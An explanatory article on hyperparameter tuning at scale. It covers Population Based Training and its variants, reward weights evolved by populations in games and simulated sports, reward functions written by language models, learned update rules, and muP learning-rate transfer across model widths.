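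Waymo (2019) describes how the self-driving car company worked with DeepMind to apply PBT to a network that draws boxes around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. They wanted to keep finding over 99 percent of them while reducing false positives, boxes drawn where there was nothing. Until then, according to Electronic Design, researchers usually trained many models in parallel or watched the runs and stopped the weakest by hand. PBT compared the networks every 15 minutes. Business Insider reports that false positives fell by 24 percent relative to Waymo's previous algorithm, with half the training time and computing power. These are the companies' own figures, and the comparison does not show how random search would have done with the same compute. Waymo later built PBT into its systems, according to VentureBeat, and Waymo (2020) reports that a modified form of Population Based Augmentation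 also improved detection from lidar, the cars' laser sensors.

### Why selection favors quick gains

PBT selects members by their current scores, although the goal is a good model at the end of training. Jaderberg and colleagues called the method greedy for this reason. The learning rate is the clearest example because lowering it improves the score almost at once, even when keeping it high would lead to a better final model. Successive halving can make the same mistake when it stops high-rate runs early, but PBT repeats the mistake every round, and each member that copies a low rate may then lower it further.

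Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, measured the damage on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labeled photographs. They used PBT to control only the learning rate of an image classifier, with a population of 50 whose scores were compared every 2,400 steps. A well-known hand-tuned schedule keeps the rate at its peak until epoch 30 and divides it by ten at epochs 30, 60 and 80. PBT lowered the rate from the start, and had gone through about 15 rounds of selection by epoch 30. New classifiers trained with PBT's schedules reached 71.7 percent accuracy on average, compared with 76.6 percent for the hand-tuned schedule.

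PBT's greedy selection also reduces the variety of the population. Jaderberg and colleagues traced the ancestry of their final models in two experiments and found that all the models in each descended from a single initial member. Doulazmi and colleagues distinguish this loss of diversity from the collapse of hyperparameters towards low values. In their test with fixed hyperparameters, PBT sometimes did worse than separate agents even though the settings could not collapse. In another experiment, a simulated humanoid stopped improving after 340 million steps of a much longer run. The environment had local optima, such as running on one leg, and any agent that tried to leave one scored badly at first and was likely to be replaced.

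In their work with Waymo, DeepMind researchers enlarged the population and divided it into "niches" whose members competed only with each other. They also gave unusual networks an advantage, as VentureBeat describes.

### Attempts to look further ahead

Dalibard and Jaderberg's remedy, FIRE PBT, also splits the population into groups. One group works like ordinary PBT and soon ends up with low learning rates. Another is judged by how well its networks are likely to do later. Separate workers called evaluators copy the networks' weights, train them with the low-rate group's settings and measure how fast they improve. This relies on the assumption that, of two networks with similar scores and similar settings, the one improving faster will finish better. A high-rate network with a mediocre score can therefore stay in the population, and if its evaluator overtakes the low-rate group's best member,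 that member copies the evaluator's weights. More groups can be added in a chain, each judged with the settings of the next.

With 50 workers, FIRE PBT found schedules that reached 76.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet, almost as high as the hand-tuned schedule, and with 22 workers it reached 76.0 percent. It also learned faster than PBT and random search on two simulated robots. But the ImageNet result took about as much compute as 50 training runs to roughly match a schedule that people already had. FIRE PBT would be more useful on a new problem where nobody has a good schedule.

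*Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits* (2020) addresses a different weakness, the random perturbation in step 4. Its method, PB2, fits a Gaussian process to recent changes in score and uses it to choose the next settings, much as Bayesian optimization chooses a trial. This should help small populations, which cannot try many random changes. PB2 also has a mathematical guarantee that its average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. In *To be greedy, or not to be*, Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) found that this shortfall is measured against the greedy schedule, which takes the best immediate gain at every round, rather than the best schedule overall. In their experiments, the Bayesian variants of PBT tended to be greedier than the others, which helped on tasks where quick gains lead to good final results and hurt elsewhere.

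Doulazmi and colleagues attribute the problem to how often members compare scores. Frequent comparisons favor quick gains, while rare ones let weak members waste compute for longer. Their method, MF-PBT, runs four groups of eight agents, which compare scores every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. If an agent from a slower group beats one from a faster group, the faster group can copy the winner's weights and hyperparameters. If the agent from the faster group wins, the slower group can copy only its weights, so a learning rate that has fallen too early cannot spread to the slower groups.

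They tested it on five simulated robots, with 32 agents for every method and seven repeats. The scores below are for the best agent after 50 million and one billion steps:

| | Random search, 50M | PBT, 50M | Random search, 1B | PBT, 1B | MF-PBT, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
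| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

On Walker2D, PBT was well ahead at 50 million steps and then hardly improved, while random search more than doubled its score. PB2 also fell behind random search in the long run. The test was hard for PBT because the team tuned only two hyperparameters, chosen because they were especially prone to early collapse. The team also used the shortest interval, one million steps, for PBT itself. Most of the PBT runs with longer intervals beat random search, but the best interval varied by robot.

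Four groups of eight are too many when only eight training runs are possible in total. For that case, *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) proposes IPBT, which uses one small population and changes the interval between score comparisons over time. It starts by comparing scores after every 1 percent of training. When progress stalls, it doubles the interval and restarts the population. Half the members get new random weights. The others keep their old weights, shrunk to a fifth of their size and with some noise added, which preserves part of what they learned but lets them move away from weights that have stopped improving.

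On eight image and robot tasks, with a population of eight members, IPBT did better on average than random search, ASHA and a version of SMAC with early stopping. It also beat four older PBT variants, even though the researchers ran each of them with four intervals and kept the best result for every task. A fifth variant, BG-PBT, scored slightly higher than IPBT when tuned this way, but the difference was not statistically significant and the tuning took four times the compute. FIRE PBT came last among the PBT variants, probably because eight members are too few to divide into groups.

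Chebykin and colleagues also trained new models with the schedules that IPBT had found. On three image data sets, the new models were as good as the originals or slightly better. On the humanoid robot, the typical score dropped from 9,272 to 6,939, and reusing the best settings found by ASHA led to a similar drop. They suggest that in reinforcement learning, it may be better to treat PBT as a way to train one good model than as a way to find settings for the next.

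Some extensions of PBT change what it selects for. In some, the population evolves the reward that its agents learn from. *Multi-Objective Population Based Training*, by Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues, selects for two goals at once, such as accuracy and fairness.

### The difficulty with pretraining a language model

PBT improved on a heavily tuned schedule for the 2017 translation models, which were transformers, like today's language models. But each member of that population fitted on a single GPU. *Efficient population based hyperparameter scheduling*, a paper on medical imaging, notes that when one network already occupies every GPU in a workstation, none are left to train other members in parallel, and the compute needed for training grows in proportion to the size of the population. SmolLM3 trained on 384 GPUs for 30 days, so the recommended minimum of 20 members would need 7,680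 GPUs for a month, or the original 384 for 20 months. The finished model would contain one run's worth of training, and the other 95 percent of the compute would have gone into weights that PBT discarded.

Each copy also moves more data at this scale. The weights of a 375-billion-parameter model occupy 750 gigabytes at two bytes each, and AdamW's two running averages add another three terabytes at four bytes each. A cluster can move that much data if copies are infrequent. Infrequent copying would also make PBT less greedy, but would leave fewer chances to adjust settings during the run.

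Greedy selection would be a particular problem in pretraining because many developers now hold the learning rate at its peak until a late, steep decay. A population selected by current validation loss would tend to drop the members that kept their rate high. The remedies might help, but the evidence for them comes from image classifiers and simulated robots. Chebykin and colleagues leave transformers to future work.

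It would take less compute to run the population on small models and use only the resulting schedule to train the large one, as Ho and colleagues did with images. Their schedule set the probability and strength of image changes, which can keep the same meaning in a larger network. A learning rate is harder to carry over because its best value usually changes with model size.

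## What happens when the population also evolves the reward?

In reinforcement learning, researchers also have to choose the reward. An untrained simulated football player almost never scores, so a reward for goals alone gives it little to learn from. Researchers add smaller rewards for useful steps, such as moving towards the ball, a practice called reward shaping. If the reward for approaching the ball is too large, the player may learn to chase it and nothing else. The sizes of these rewards are hyperparameters, so PBT can tune them along with the others.

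Tuning then has these two levels:

inner level: the agent changes its behavior to maximize the expected sum of γᵗ · w(eₜ)

outer level: the population changes w to maximize the probability of winning

Here eₜ is the event at step t, w(eₜ) is its weight, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. The weighted sum is the agent's internal reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning handles the inner level and PBT the outer one.

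### Capture the Flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) applied this to the Capture the Flag mode of Quake III Arena, a first-person video game. A team scores a capture by carrying the other team's flag to its own base while its own flag is there. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents trained in teams of two on randomly generated maps and saw only the pixels on the screen and the game points.

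An agent takes 4,500 actions in a game and receives the result only at the end. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, a reward one minute away counts for about 0.01 percent of its full value. Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing.

The team therefore gave rewards for 13 kinds of event. Quake's own scoring gives 6 points for capturing a flag, 5 when a teammate captures one, 2 for tagging an opponent who has the flag, and 1 each for picking up a flag, returning one or tagging any other opponent. The other seven events, including an opponent capturing the flag, are worth nothing under that scoring.

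In the main experiment, PBT replaced these points with evolved weights. The 30 agents started with random weights between 0.1 and 10 in size, positive for events that help the agent's team and negative for events that hurt it. Each later change raised or lowered a weight by 20 percent, so no weight could switch sign and, for example, reward an agent when the opponents captured a flag.

PBT also tuned the learning rate, the weight on keeping the agent's actions random, the weights of several auxiliary training tasks, and how often the slow part of the agent's network updated, which ranged from every 5 to every 20 steps. The fast part updated at every step. The program periodically paired two agents and used their past results to estimate how often a team of one would beat a team of the other. If one agent's estimated chance of winning was at least 70 percent, the other agent copied its network,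 reward weights and hyperparameters. Each copied reward weight and hyperparameter then had a 5 percent chance of changing, and the agent played 1,000 games before it could change again. Each agent trained for about 450,000 games, or roughly four years of play.

To separate the effects of these components, the team trained simpler versions and tested them on a task called fetch, which is Capture the Flag without opponents. None of the agents below had trained on it:

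| Training | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play with Quake's points | 9 |
| PBT with Quake's points | 14 |
| PBT with evolved rewards | 23 |
| PBT with evolved rewards and the two-speed network | 37 |

The second and third versions differ only in the reward, so evolving it raised the score from 14 to 23. However, fetch measures how well two agents navigate and share the work, not how well they defend or tag. The comparisons also left out new agents trained with the final evolved weights held fixed, so they do not show whether the benefit came from those values or from changing them during training.

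### The tournament and the evolved weights

Forty people who had experience with first-person games played in a tournament, in random teams with and against the agents, without knowing which players were human. Synced (2019) gives Elo ratings of 1,600 for the agents, 1,300 for strong human players and 1,050 for average ones. The study's team version of Elo adds teammates' ratings together, so these ratings give two agents about a 97 percent chance of beating two strong humans. On average, a team of two humans captured 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents.

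The team also asked two professional game testers to look for weaknesses in the agents. On one fixed map, after six hours of practice, the testers had learned and drawn the agents' preferred routes, and they won consistently by avoiding those routes. When the map changed every game, they won only 25 percent of the time, even after twelve hours of practice in total.

Part of the agents' advantage came from better aim and faster reactions. They hit 80 percent of the opponents they tried to tag and reacted to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 48 percent and 559 milliseconds for humans. *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's account of the version published in *Science* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), describes agents trained with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds. Strong human players still won only 21 percent of games against them. In a survey, tournament participants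 rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

Jaderberg and colleagues plot how three of the 13 evolved reward weights changed during training, relative to the others. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag started large and later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the opponents both doubled. Over the same period, the agents spent more time defending their base. Quake's default points include no penalty for the opponents' captures, so agents trained on them had less direct encouragement to defend.

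Nobody on the team had decided how much the agents should care about defense. But the rise in that penalty is evidence only that it helped agents win against that population at that stage of training. It is also weak evidence about any single weight, because a weight can spread when its agent is strong for some other reason.

### From chasing the ball to passing it

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, evolved rewards for two-a-side football between simple simulated bodies. Each match lasted up to 45 seconds and ended with the first goal. The internal reward combined terms for scoring, conceding, moving towards the ball, and moving the ball towards the opponents' goal, with no term for teammates. PBT tuned the weights on these terms in a population of 32 agents, and an agent became a candidate for replacement when its expected win rate against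 another agent fell below 47 percent.

In one version, PBT also tuned a separate discount factor for each part of the reward, so an agent could plan far ahead for goals but only a short way ahead for reaching the ball. During training, the discount factors for goals and for moving the ball upfield rose, while the one for reaching the ball favored immediate rewards.

The shaping rewards helped the agents start winning early, and the weight on moving towards the ball then fell quickly compared with the others. The penalty for conceding first dropped towards zero and later rose again, so the agents learned to score before learning to defend. At first, both teammates crowded around the ball. Later they spread out, and passes of more than 10 meters became as common as interceptions over the same distance, although the overall rate of passing stayed flat. In a test with two opponents in front of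 the player with the ball, an agent from early in training always tried to dribble past them, while a later version looked for its teammate and passed.

How often an agent wins depends on its opponents. Liu and colleagues tested their agents against three teams from earlier experiments. Team A won or drew 60 percent of its games against B, B did so in 71 percent against C, and C in 65 percent against A. Yet B had the highest Elo rating of the three, which implied that it would beat A 62 percent of the time. Similarly, the version with separate discount factors had the highest Elo rating among the newly trained agents but did worse than a simpler version against these three teams. Selecting agents for wins within their own population can therefore favor agents that do worse against outsiders.

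Adding more rewards can also make the search harder. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) tried extra shaping rewards meant to encourage coordination. The players moved and controlled the ball about as well as they did without these rewards, but the ball's average speed towards the opponents' goal was about 30 percent lower, and the players did worse overall. The larger set of reward weights seemed to be harder for PBT to tune, possibly because the population had only 16 agents.

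### Selecting for the individual or the group

In football, a player wins when the team wins, but *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used two games in which an individual can do well at the group's expense. In Cleanup, five players collect apples, which grow only if someone leaves the field to clean a polluted water supply, and cleaning earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so players who quickly take them all destroy their own supply.

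Each agent received one point per apple plus an intrinsic reward from a small neural network with two hidden units. The network's inputs were the points all five players had recently earned, with the weight of older points halving about every 27 steps. Evolution could make other players' points raise an agent's intrinsic reward, lower it or have no effect. It changed the network's weights by adding or subtracting 0.1, so they could switch sign, unlike the weights in Capture the Flag.

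In a population of 50 agents, groups with no intrinsic reward scored zero in Cleanup and about 400 in Harvest, which is what they get if everyone collects as fast as possible. Giving each agent its own reward network, selected by that agent's own score, did not help in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest. Selection worked against agents that spent their time cleaning, because cleaning raised their rivals' scores.

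Two changes to the design produced cooperation. In the first, the program grouped agents by how cooperative they had recently been, so agents that cleaned played mostly with others that cleaned. This worked only with the evolved reward networks. In the second, all five players in a game shared one reward network, which was selected on the group's total score. Their policy networks, which chose the actions, were still selected on individual scores. With random groups, the second method did as well as the first and as a reward that researchers had designed by hand.

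In the shared design, the players have the same reward and selection judges it by the group's score, so the experiment does not show how much each change contributes. The evolved networks also differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was enough for the network to reward agents for other players' earnings. In Harvest, the network had two large weights of opposite sign, perhaps because agents also had to discourage others from taking too many apples. The approach assumes that each agent can see exactly what the others have earned, which is rarely true outside a simulation.

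Each game's rules were the same for the selfish and cooperative populations. The populations differed in whether the researchers selected reward networks for individual or group success, and evolution then produced internal rewards that promoted that kind of success.

### Rewards written by language models

These experiments tuned weights within a structure that people had designed. Newer methods have a language model write the whole reward function as code. In *Eureka* (2023), the model receives a task description and the simulator's source code, and writes a batch of candidate reward functions. The program trains an agent with each one and scores the results using a fitness function supplied by a person. The model then receives the best candidate and a summary of how training went, and writes the next batch. With the default of 16 candidates per batch, each round requires up to 16 training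 runs.

According to *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on most of its tasks, but the method must be given a fitness function that defines good performance. This function has the same role as winning in Capture the Flag.

Many of Eureka's successors change how the search proposes new rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes R*, which makes a quarter of each batch of rewards by inserting part of one earlier reward into another, without calling the language model. R* also has the language model write programs that compare stretches of behavior, and fits the numbers in each reward to those comparisons, much as developers fit reward models to human preferences. Another method in the review, which is close to PBT, trains a population of agents, each with its own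 reward function. From time to time, the language model rewrites the less successful functions based on the best one, and their agents restart as copies of the best agent.

*RF-Agent* (2026) treats reward design as a tree search, in which each new function branches from an earlier one. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) points out that all these methods use fixed rules to decide which past candidates the model sees and how to change them, and proposes an agentic search instead. Its comparisons allow each search 72 reward functions for walking and running tasks and 128 for tasks in three other areas.

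Another approach is to give the model better feedback. Eureka gives its model only numbers, such as the average and maximum of each part of the reward, and a robot that walks could produce the same averages as one that hops. *RDA* (2026) uses a model to identify what went wrong from images of the agent's behavior.

Some recent work also lets models do part of the selection. One method in the *Bird's-Eye View* review trained a racing agent without using a fitness function during the search. One model described pairs of video clips, another picked the better driver in each pair, and a person gave feedback on the overall winner. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) ran a small version of Eureka with GPT-6 Astra, using two rounds of two candidates. The model compared the candidates itself instead of following a fixed selection rule, but it still received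 results from a task evaluation that the researchers had fixed before the search.

### Learning the update rule

A reward indicates which outcomes are good, and a separate update rule determines how the agent changes in response. Researchers have traditionally written these rules by hand. Most rules have the agent predict its future reward, called the value, and use the prediction errors to adjust its behavior. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) investigated whether a program could use data to discover alternatives to basic concepts such as value.

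A later version of this idea appeared in *Nature* in 2025. It learns the rule from the experience of a population of agents in many environments, and the rule determines how the agents' predictions and behavior change. According to the abstract, quoted in Briefly's *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, the discovered rule beat all existing ones on the Atari benchmark, a standard set of video games. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) adds that the rule worked on three benchmarks not used in its training, including the dungeon game NetHack, and that a second rule, learned from a wider range of environments, was stronger.

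The rule did more than rediscover value. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) report on the project's web page, *disco rl*, that the agents' predictions also captured other information about the near future, such as how random the agents' actions were about to become and whether a large reward was coming.

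## Why can a learning rate tuned on a small model suit a large one?

A transformer's width is the number of values in the vector that represents each token as it passes through the layers. Standard parameterization combines the usual initialization with one learning rate for the whole network. In this setup, the best learning rate falls as the width grows, so a rate tuned on a narrow model can be far too high for a wide one.

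*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) shows that the best learning rate for simple image classifiers shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. The best rate for the narrowest network made the widest one perform very poorly or diverge. The researchers also tuned a translation model at a quarter of its full width and copied the settings to the full 40-million-parameter model, which diverged under standard parameterization.

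Developers had already adjusted to this by trial and error. The research group EleutherAI plotted the learning rates of GPT-3, LLaMA, Gopher and other large language models against their widths and found that the rates fell roughly in proportion to 1/width. The largest models deviated slightly from the trend, possibly because thorough tuning at that size was too expensive.

Maximal update parameterization (muP) replaces trial and error with a rule derived from the mathematics of wide networks. The developer tunes a base learning rate on a small model and reuses it for the large one. muP converts this base rate into a separate rate for each type of layer.

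### How far one update moves a hidden layer

A single unit in a hidden layer of width n computes

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the x's are the values from the layer below, each about 1 in size, and the w's are the unit's weights. At the start of training, the weights are random numbers with a variance of 1/n, so each is typically about 1/√n in size. About half of the products are positive and half negative, and they mostly cancel. A sum of n such random terms grows only as √n, so y has a typical size of √n × 1/√n = 1 at any width.

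Training changes the weights in a less random way. Adam, which is AdamW without weight decay, divides each weight's average gradient by that gradient's typical size, so every weight moves by about the learning rate η. The gradient for weight wⱼ is g · xⱼ, where g is the gradient for the unit's output. After a first step on a single example, the weight has therefore changed by

Δwⱼ = −η · sign(g) · sign(xⱼ)

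If the same input comes through again, the output has moved by

Δy = −η · sign(g) · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

The terms in the brackets are all positive, so they don't cancel, and the output moves by about n times the learning rate. Keeping that movement the same at every width requires a learning rate proportional to 1/n.

Suppose a sweep at width 256 finds a best learning rate of 0.008. The width times the learning rate is then about 2. If the model is widened to 4,096 at the same rate, the product rises to about 33, and each update changes the layer's output 16 times as much. Dividing the rate by 16, to 0.0005, brings the product back to about 2. Real updates change the output less than these figures, because examples differ and warmup keeps the first steps small, but the ratio between the two widths is the same.

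### The alignment assumption

The derivation assumes alignment, meaning that changes to a layer's weights stay correlated with the layer's inputs, including inputs from text the model has not yet seen. Microsoft's *µTransfer*, a general-audience account of the research, explains that updates come from data and so contain correlations that the random starting weights lack. EleutherAI adds that the inputs at successive steps come from the same distribution, so an update that lines up with one batch tends to line up with the next.

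Without alignment, the changes would add up like random numbers, so the output would move by only about √n times the learning rate. The rate would then have to fall as 1/√n. In the example, the right hidden-layer rate at width 4,096 would be 0.002, four times the muP value.

Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, measured alignment throughout training and concluded that the earlier theory may be too cautious. The scaling rule that worked best in their experiments was often one that the theory's assumptions would have ruled out. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) examines why, under standard parameterization, the best learning rates fall more slowly with width n than the theory predicts, with a gap that grows as √n. The gap must have some cause other than weak alignment,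 even though weak alignment would explain a gap of exactly this size. When the researchers trained transformers of different widths with AdamW, alignment hardly depended on width even after about 2,000 batches, so the theory's assumption about alignment held up reasonably well.

### Rules for the other layers

The learning rate for the embedding, the table that turns each token into a vector, can stay constant as width grows, unlike the rate for hidden layers. A token selects one row of this table, so there is no sum over n terms, and each value in the row moves by about the learning rate at any width.

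The output layer turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Each logit is a sum of n products that line up during training, as in a hidden layer. muP can control this sum by multiplying it by a factor proportional to 1/n, which allows the learning rate to stay constant. With a base width of 256 and m = n/256, the rules for Adam are:

| | Embedding | Hidden layers | Output layer |
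|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization variance | Constant | Divided by m | Constant |
| Learning rate | Constant | Divided by m | Constant |
| Multiplier on the result | Constant | Constant | Divided by m |
| Learning rate at width 256 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Learning rate at width 4,096 | 0.008 | 0.0005 | 0.008 |
| Multiplier at width 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 1/16 |

Biases and the weights of normalization layers follow the rules in the embedding column. Attention, the part of a transformer that compares tokens with each other, needs one more change. It scores each pair of tokens by multiplying two vectors of length d entry by entry and adding up the products. Standard transformers divide the sum by √d, which is right for unrelated vectors. muP divides it by d, because training makes the two vectors line up.

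Published muP tables often look different from this one but describe the same training. With Adam, multiplying a layer's multiplier by any number and dividing both its starting weights and its learning rate by that number leaves the network's outputs unchanged throughout training. The output layer at width 4,096 could therefore have a multiplier of 1, starting weights one sixteenth as large and a learning rate of 0.0005.

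Lowering a single learning rate for the whole network would not have the same effect. At 0.0005, the hidden layers would be stable, but the embedding would learn 16 times more slowly than it did in the small model. *Tensor Programs V* gives this as the reason wide transformers did worse under standard parameterization than under muP, even after the researchers tuned the learning rate at full width. Some wide models did worse than narrower ones. Everett and colleagues warn that a mismatch between layers may appear only once the model passes a certain size.

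### The infinite-width argument

muP is based on a theory of how a network behaves as its width tends to infinity. *Tensor Programs V* introduces the idea with a sum of n random numbers multiplied by an adjustable factor c. If some score depends on the result, the best c keeps shrinking as n grows. Writing c as α/√n fixes this, because the result then approaches a normal distribution and the best α approaches a fixed value. The best α for a small n can therefore be reused for a large one. muP is meant to make a neural network's hyperparameters reusable across widths in the same way.

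In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) classified the rules by how they scale the multipliers, starting weights and learning rate with width. If the learning rate is too high, the values inside the network grow without limit. If it is too low, the network's output does not change in any fixed number of steps. Yang and Hu proved that every rule between these extremes leads to one of two limits. In a kernel limit, the output changes but the features, the internal representations that the last layer uses, stay essentially as they were at random initialization. In a feature-learning limit, the features change as well.

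Under standard parameterization with plain gradient descent, the highest stable learning rate for a network of width n falls as 1/n, and the network approaches a kernel limit. Yang and Hu compared this limit with feature learning using Word2Vec, an early method that learns a vector for each word. In the kernel limit, the vectors for American cities and states looked essentially random. In networks that learned features, the cities and states separated into two groups, more clearly as the width increased. The "maximal update" rule, muP, lets every weight matrix change as much as possible without any values growing without bound. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extended the classification of parameterizations from plain gradient descent to adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

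Since muP networks approach a definite limit as width grows, their curves of loss against learning rate should approach a limit too. If networks of widths 256 and 4,096 are both close enough to it, their losses will be lowest at nearly the same base learning rate. The theory assumes that the width is much larger than the number of training steps, which is rarely true in practice. One proxy model in *Tensor Programs V*, for example, had a width of 256 and trained for 100,000 steps. The evidence for transfer in real models therefore comes mostly from experiments.

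*Tensor Programs V* argues that muP is the only rule of this kind that allows transfer across width. Under any other feature-learning rule, some weights stop changing in the infinite-width limit, so their learning rates have no effect there, although they do in real networks. But Everett and colleagues trained tens of thousands of models with up to 26.8 billion parameters and found that all four parameterizations they tried, including the standard one, allowed transfer once each type of layer had its own learning-rate rule. The best results came from standard initialization with a constant rate for the embedding and rates proportional to 1/n for the hidden and output layers. Written in the same form, muP has the same learning rates and differs only in its smaller initial output weights. The two papers therefore disagree less than it seems, and both support a hidden-layer rate proportional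 to 1/n.

It is also unclear why transfer is so useful. For transfer to help, the best hyperparameters must settle at a width where the loss is still far from its limit. Otherwise, the small model would be as good as the large one, and there would be no need to train the large one. *Tensor Programs V* finds that the best hyperparameters do settle this early but leaves the reason as an open question.

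muP equalizes the dynamics of training across widths and makes no claim about how the finished model behaves. *Tensor Programs V* defines successful transfer by training loss, so a learning rate can transfer perfectly whether or not the large model answers questions truthfully or refuses dangerous requests.

### The coordinate check

Developers can easily make a mistake when adding muP to an existing program, because the rules affect several parts of the code and a model with one rule missing will still train. *Tensor Programs V* proposes a quick test called a coordinate check. The developer trains models of several widths for a few steps and records the average size of the values in each type of layer. If muP is working, these sizes do not grow or shrink steadily with width.

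EleutherAI ran the test on two-layer versions of GPT-2, adding one rule at a time and training for ten steps with five random seeds. Under standard parameterization, the values grew in proportion to width after every step. Correcting the variance of the hidden layers' starting weights made the values equal across widths at the start, but they still grew with width after each update. Dividing the hidden learning rate by m stopped that growth, and only the logits still grew. Dividing the logits by √m controlled them at first, but after a few steps they grew again as the weights lined up with their inputs. Dividing them by m instead prevented this growth.

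The attention rule made almost no difference in this test because the correlation it corrects for develops later in training. A coordinate check can therefore miss problems that take more than a few steps to appear. EleutherAI recommends following the check with a small learning-rate sweep at several widths. In its example, with four widths and 33 million tokens per model, the best rate shifted with width under standard parameterization but not under muP.

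*Tensor Programs V* suggests another check that takes little compute. A wider muP model should do at least as well as a narrower one throughout training. The researchers tested this on a four-layer GPT-3 model with the same settings at widths from 256 to 32,768, and found it to be true except during one brief period early in training.

### The BERT and GPT-3 experiments

The researchers call transfer with muP "muTransfer". They first compared it with random search run directly on the 40-million-parameter translation model. For the same compute, they could test either five settings on the full model or 64 on a proxy with a quarter of the width and 4 million parameters. Over 25 repeats of each search, the median translation score (BLEU) was 35.33 with transfer and 35.00 with direct tuning. Transfer was also more reliable, with a 25th-percentile score of 35.27 compared with 33.62 for direct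 tuning. When both methods tested the same number of settings, direct tuning did slightly better but used far more compute.

They then experimented with two language models, the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and BERT-large, a 2018 model that learns by filling in missing words. OpenAI researchers took part in the GPT-3 experiment.

| | BERT-large | GPT-3 6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the large model | 350 million | 6.7 billion |
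| Parameters in the proxy | 13 million | 40 million |
| Proxy runs | 256 | 467 |
| Tuning cost, relative to one full pretraining run | About the same | 7% |
| Held-out loss with earlier settings | 1.731 | 2.03 |
| Held-out loss with transferred settings | 1.683 | 1.98 |

The BERT proxy was narrower and shallower than the large model, and its runs were a tenth as long. The same search also supplied the settings for BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters, and lowered its loss from 1.995 to 1.970. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT-large's accuracy rose from 86.3 to 87.0 percent. The baseline used published settings without a new search, so this comparison does not separate the benefit of muP from the benefit of trying 256 combinations. Both models diverged when they used settings copied from the proxy under standard parameterization.

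For GPT-3, the team made small proxy models by reducing the width from 4,096 to 256 and keeping all 32 layers. They trained 350 proxies on 4 billion tokens each and 117 on 16 billion, while the large model would train on 300 billion. About a fifth of the proxy runs diverged, which wasted very little compute. The learning rate and the initialization scale had the most influence, and the team left most of the other settings at their defaults.

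The finished model performed about as well as the published 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most of the evaluations, but the comparison with the 6.7-billion-parameter baseline has several flaws. The team retrained the baseline with its original settings and discovered afterwards that it represented token positions differently from the muP model. The muP model also kept diverging in 16-bit arithmetic, so the team trained it in 32-bit, while the baseline stayed in 16-bit. The two models had different learning-rate schedules as well, though that change came from the search on the proxy. The experiment shows that settings from a 40-million-parameter model can work very well in one 168 times larger, but not how much of the improvement came from those settings. The lower loss also did not bring better results on every task. When the prompt included worked examples, the muP model correctly completed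 74.7 percent of the passages in the LAMBADA test, compared with 77.1 percent for the retrained baseline.

Settings can also transfer from a large model to a small one. Another language model, with 6 billion parameters, had repeatedly become unstable midway through training. The researchers translated its settings to a model with 100 million parameters, reproduced the instability there, and fixed it by retuning the small model.

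Some hyperparameters do not transfer well even with muP. *Tensor Programs V* lists dropout and weight decay among them, because the right amount of regularization depends on both model size and the amount of data. For the same reason, the team chose BERT's fine-tuning settings by hand. The theory also covers only width, so the evidence for transfer across depth, batch size and training length is experimental.

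### A simpler search with u-muP

muP fixes how the size of updates changes with width, but leaves open how large they should be at any given width. Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues (2024), in *u-μP*, combined it with a method called Unit Scaling, which gives weights, activations (the values that layers pass on) and gradients a typical size of 1 at the start of training.

In ordinary muP, the relative size of an update depends on the learning rate divided by the initialization scale, so the best value of each depends on the other. u-muP makes the search easier by removing the initialization scale as a separate setting and rearranging the remaining multipliers so that they interact less. To measure the interaction, Blake and colleagues tuned one hyperparameter while another was at a poor value, then moved the second to its best value and checked how far the loss was from the best achievable.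 The average gap was 0.03 with muP and 0.005 with u-muP. Developers can therefore tune u-muP's settings one at a time. In small models with u-muP, nine runs that varied only the learning rate came close to the best loss, whereas muP searches typically use a hundred or more random trials.

Larger models needed slightly more tuning. Before training models with about 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, the team found that the setting that balances attention against the other layers also mattered. Results from a proxy model of width 512 were noisy, and doubling the width made the best values clearer. The team then trained all three large models with 8-bit numbers in most of their matrix multiplications, with no significant increase in loss. The 7-billion-parameter model scored about as well on standard benchmarks as one trained with standard parameterization.

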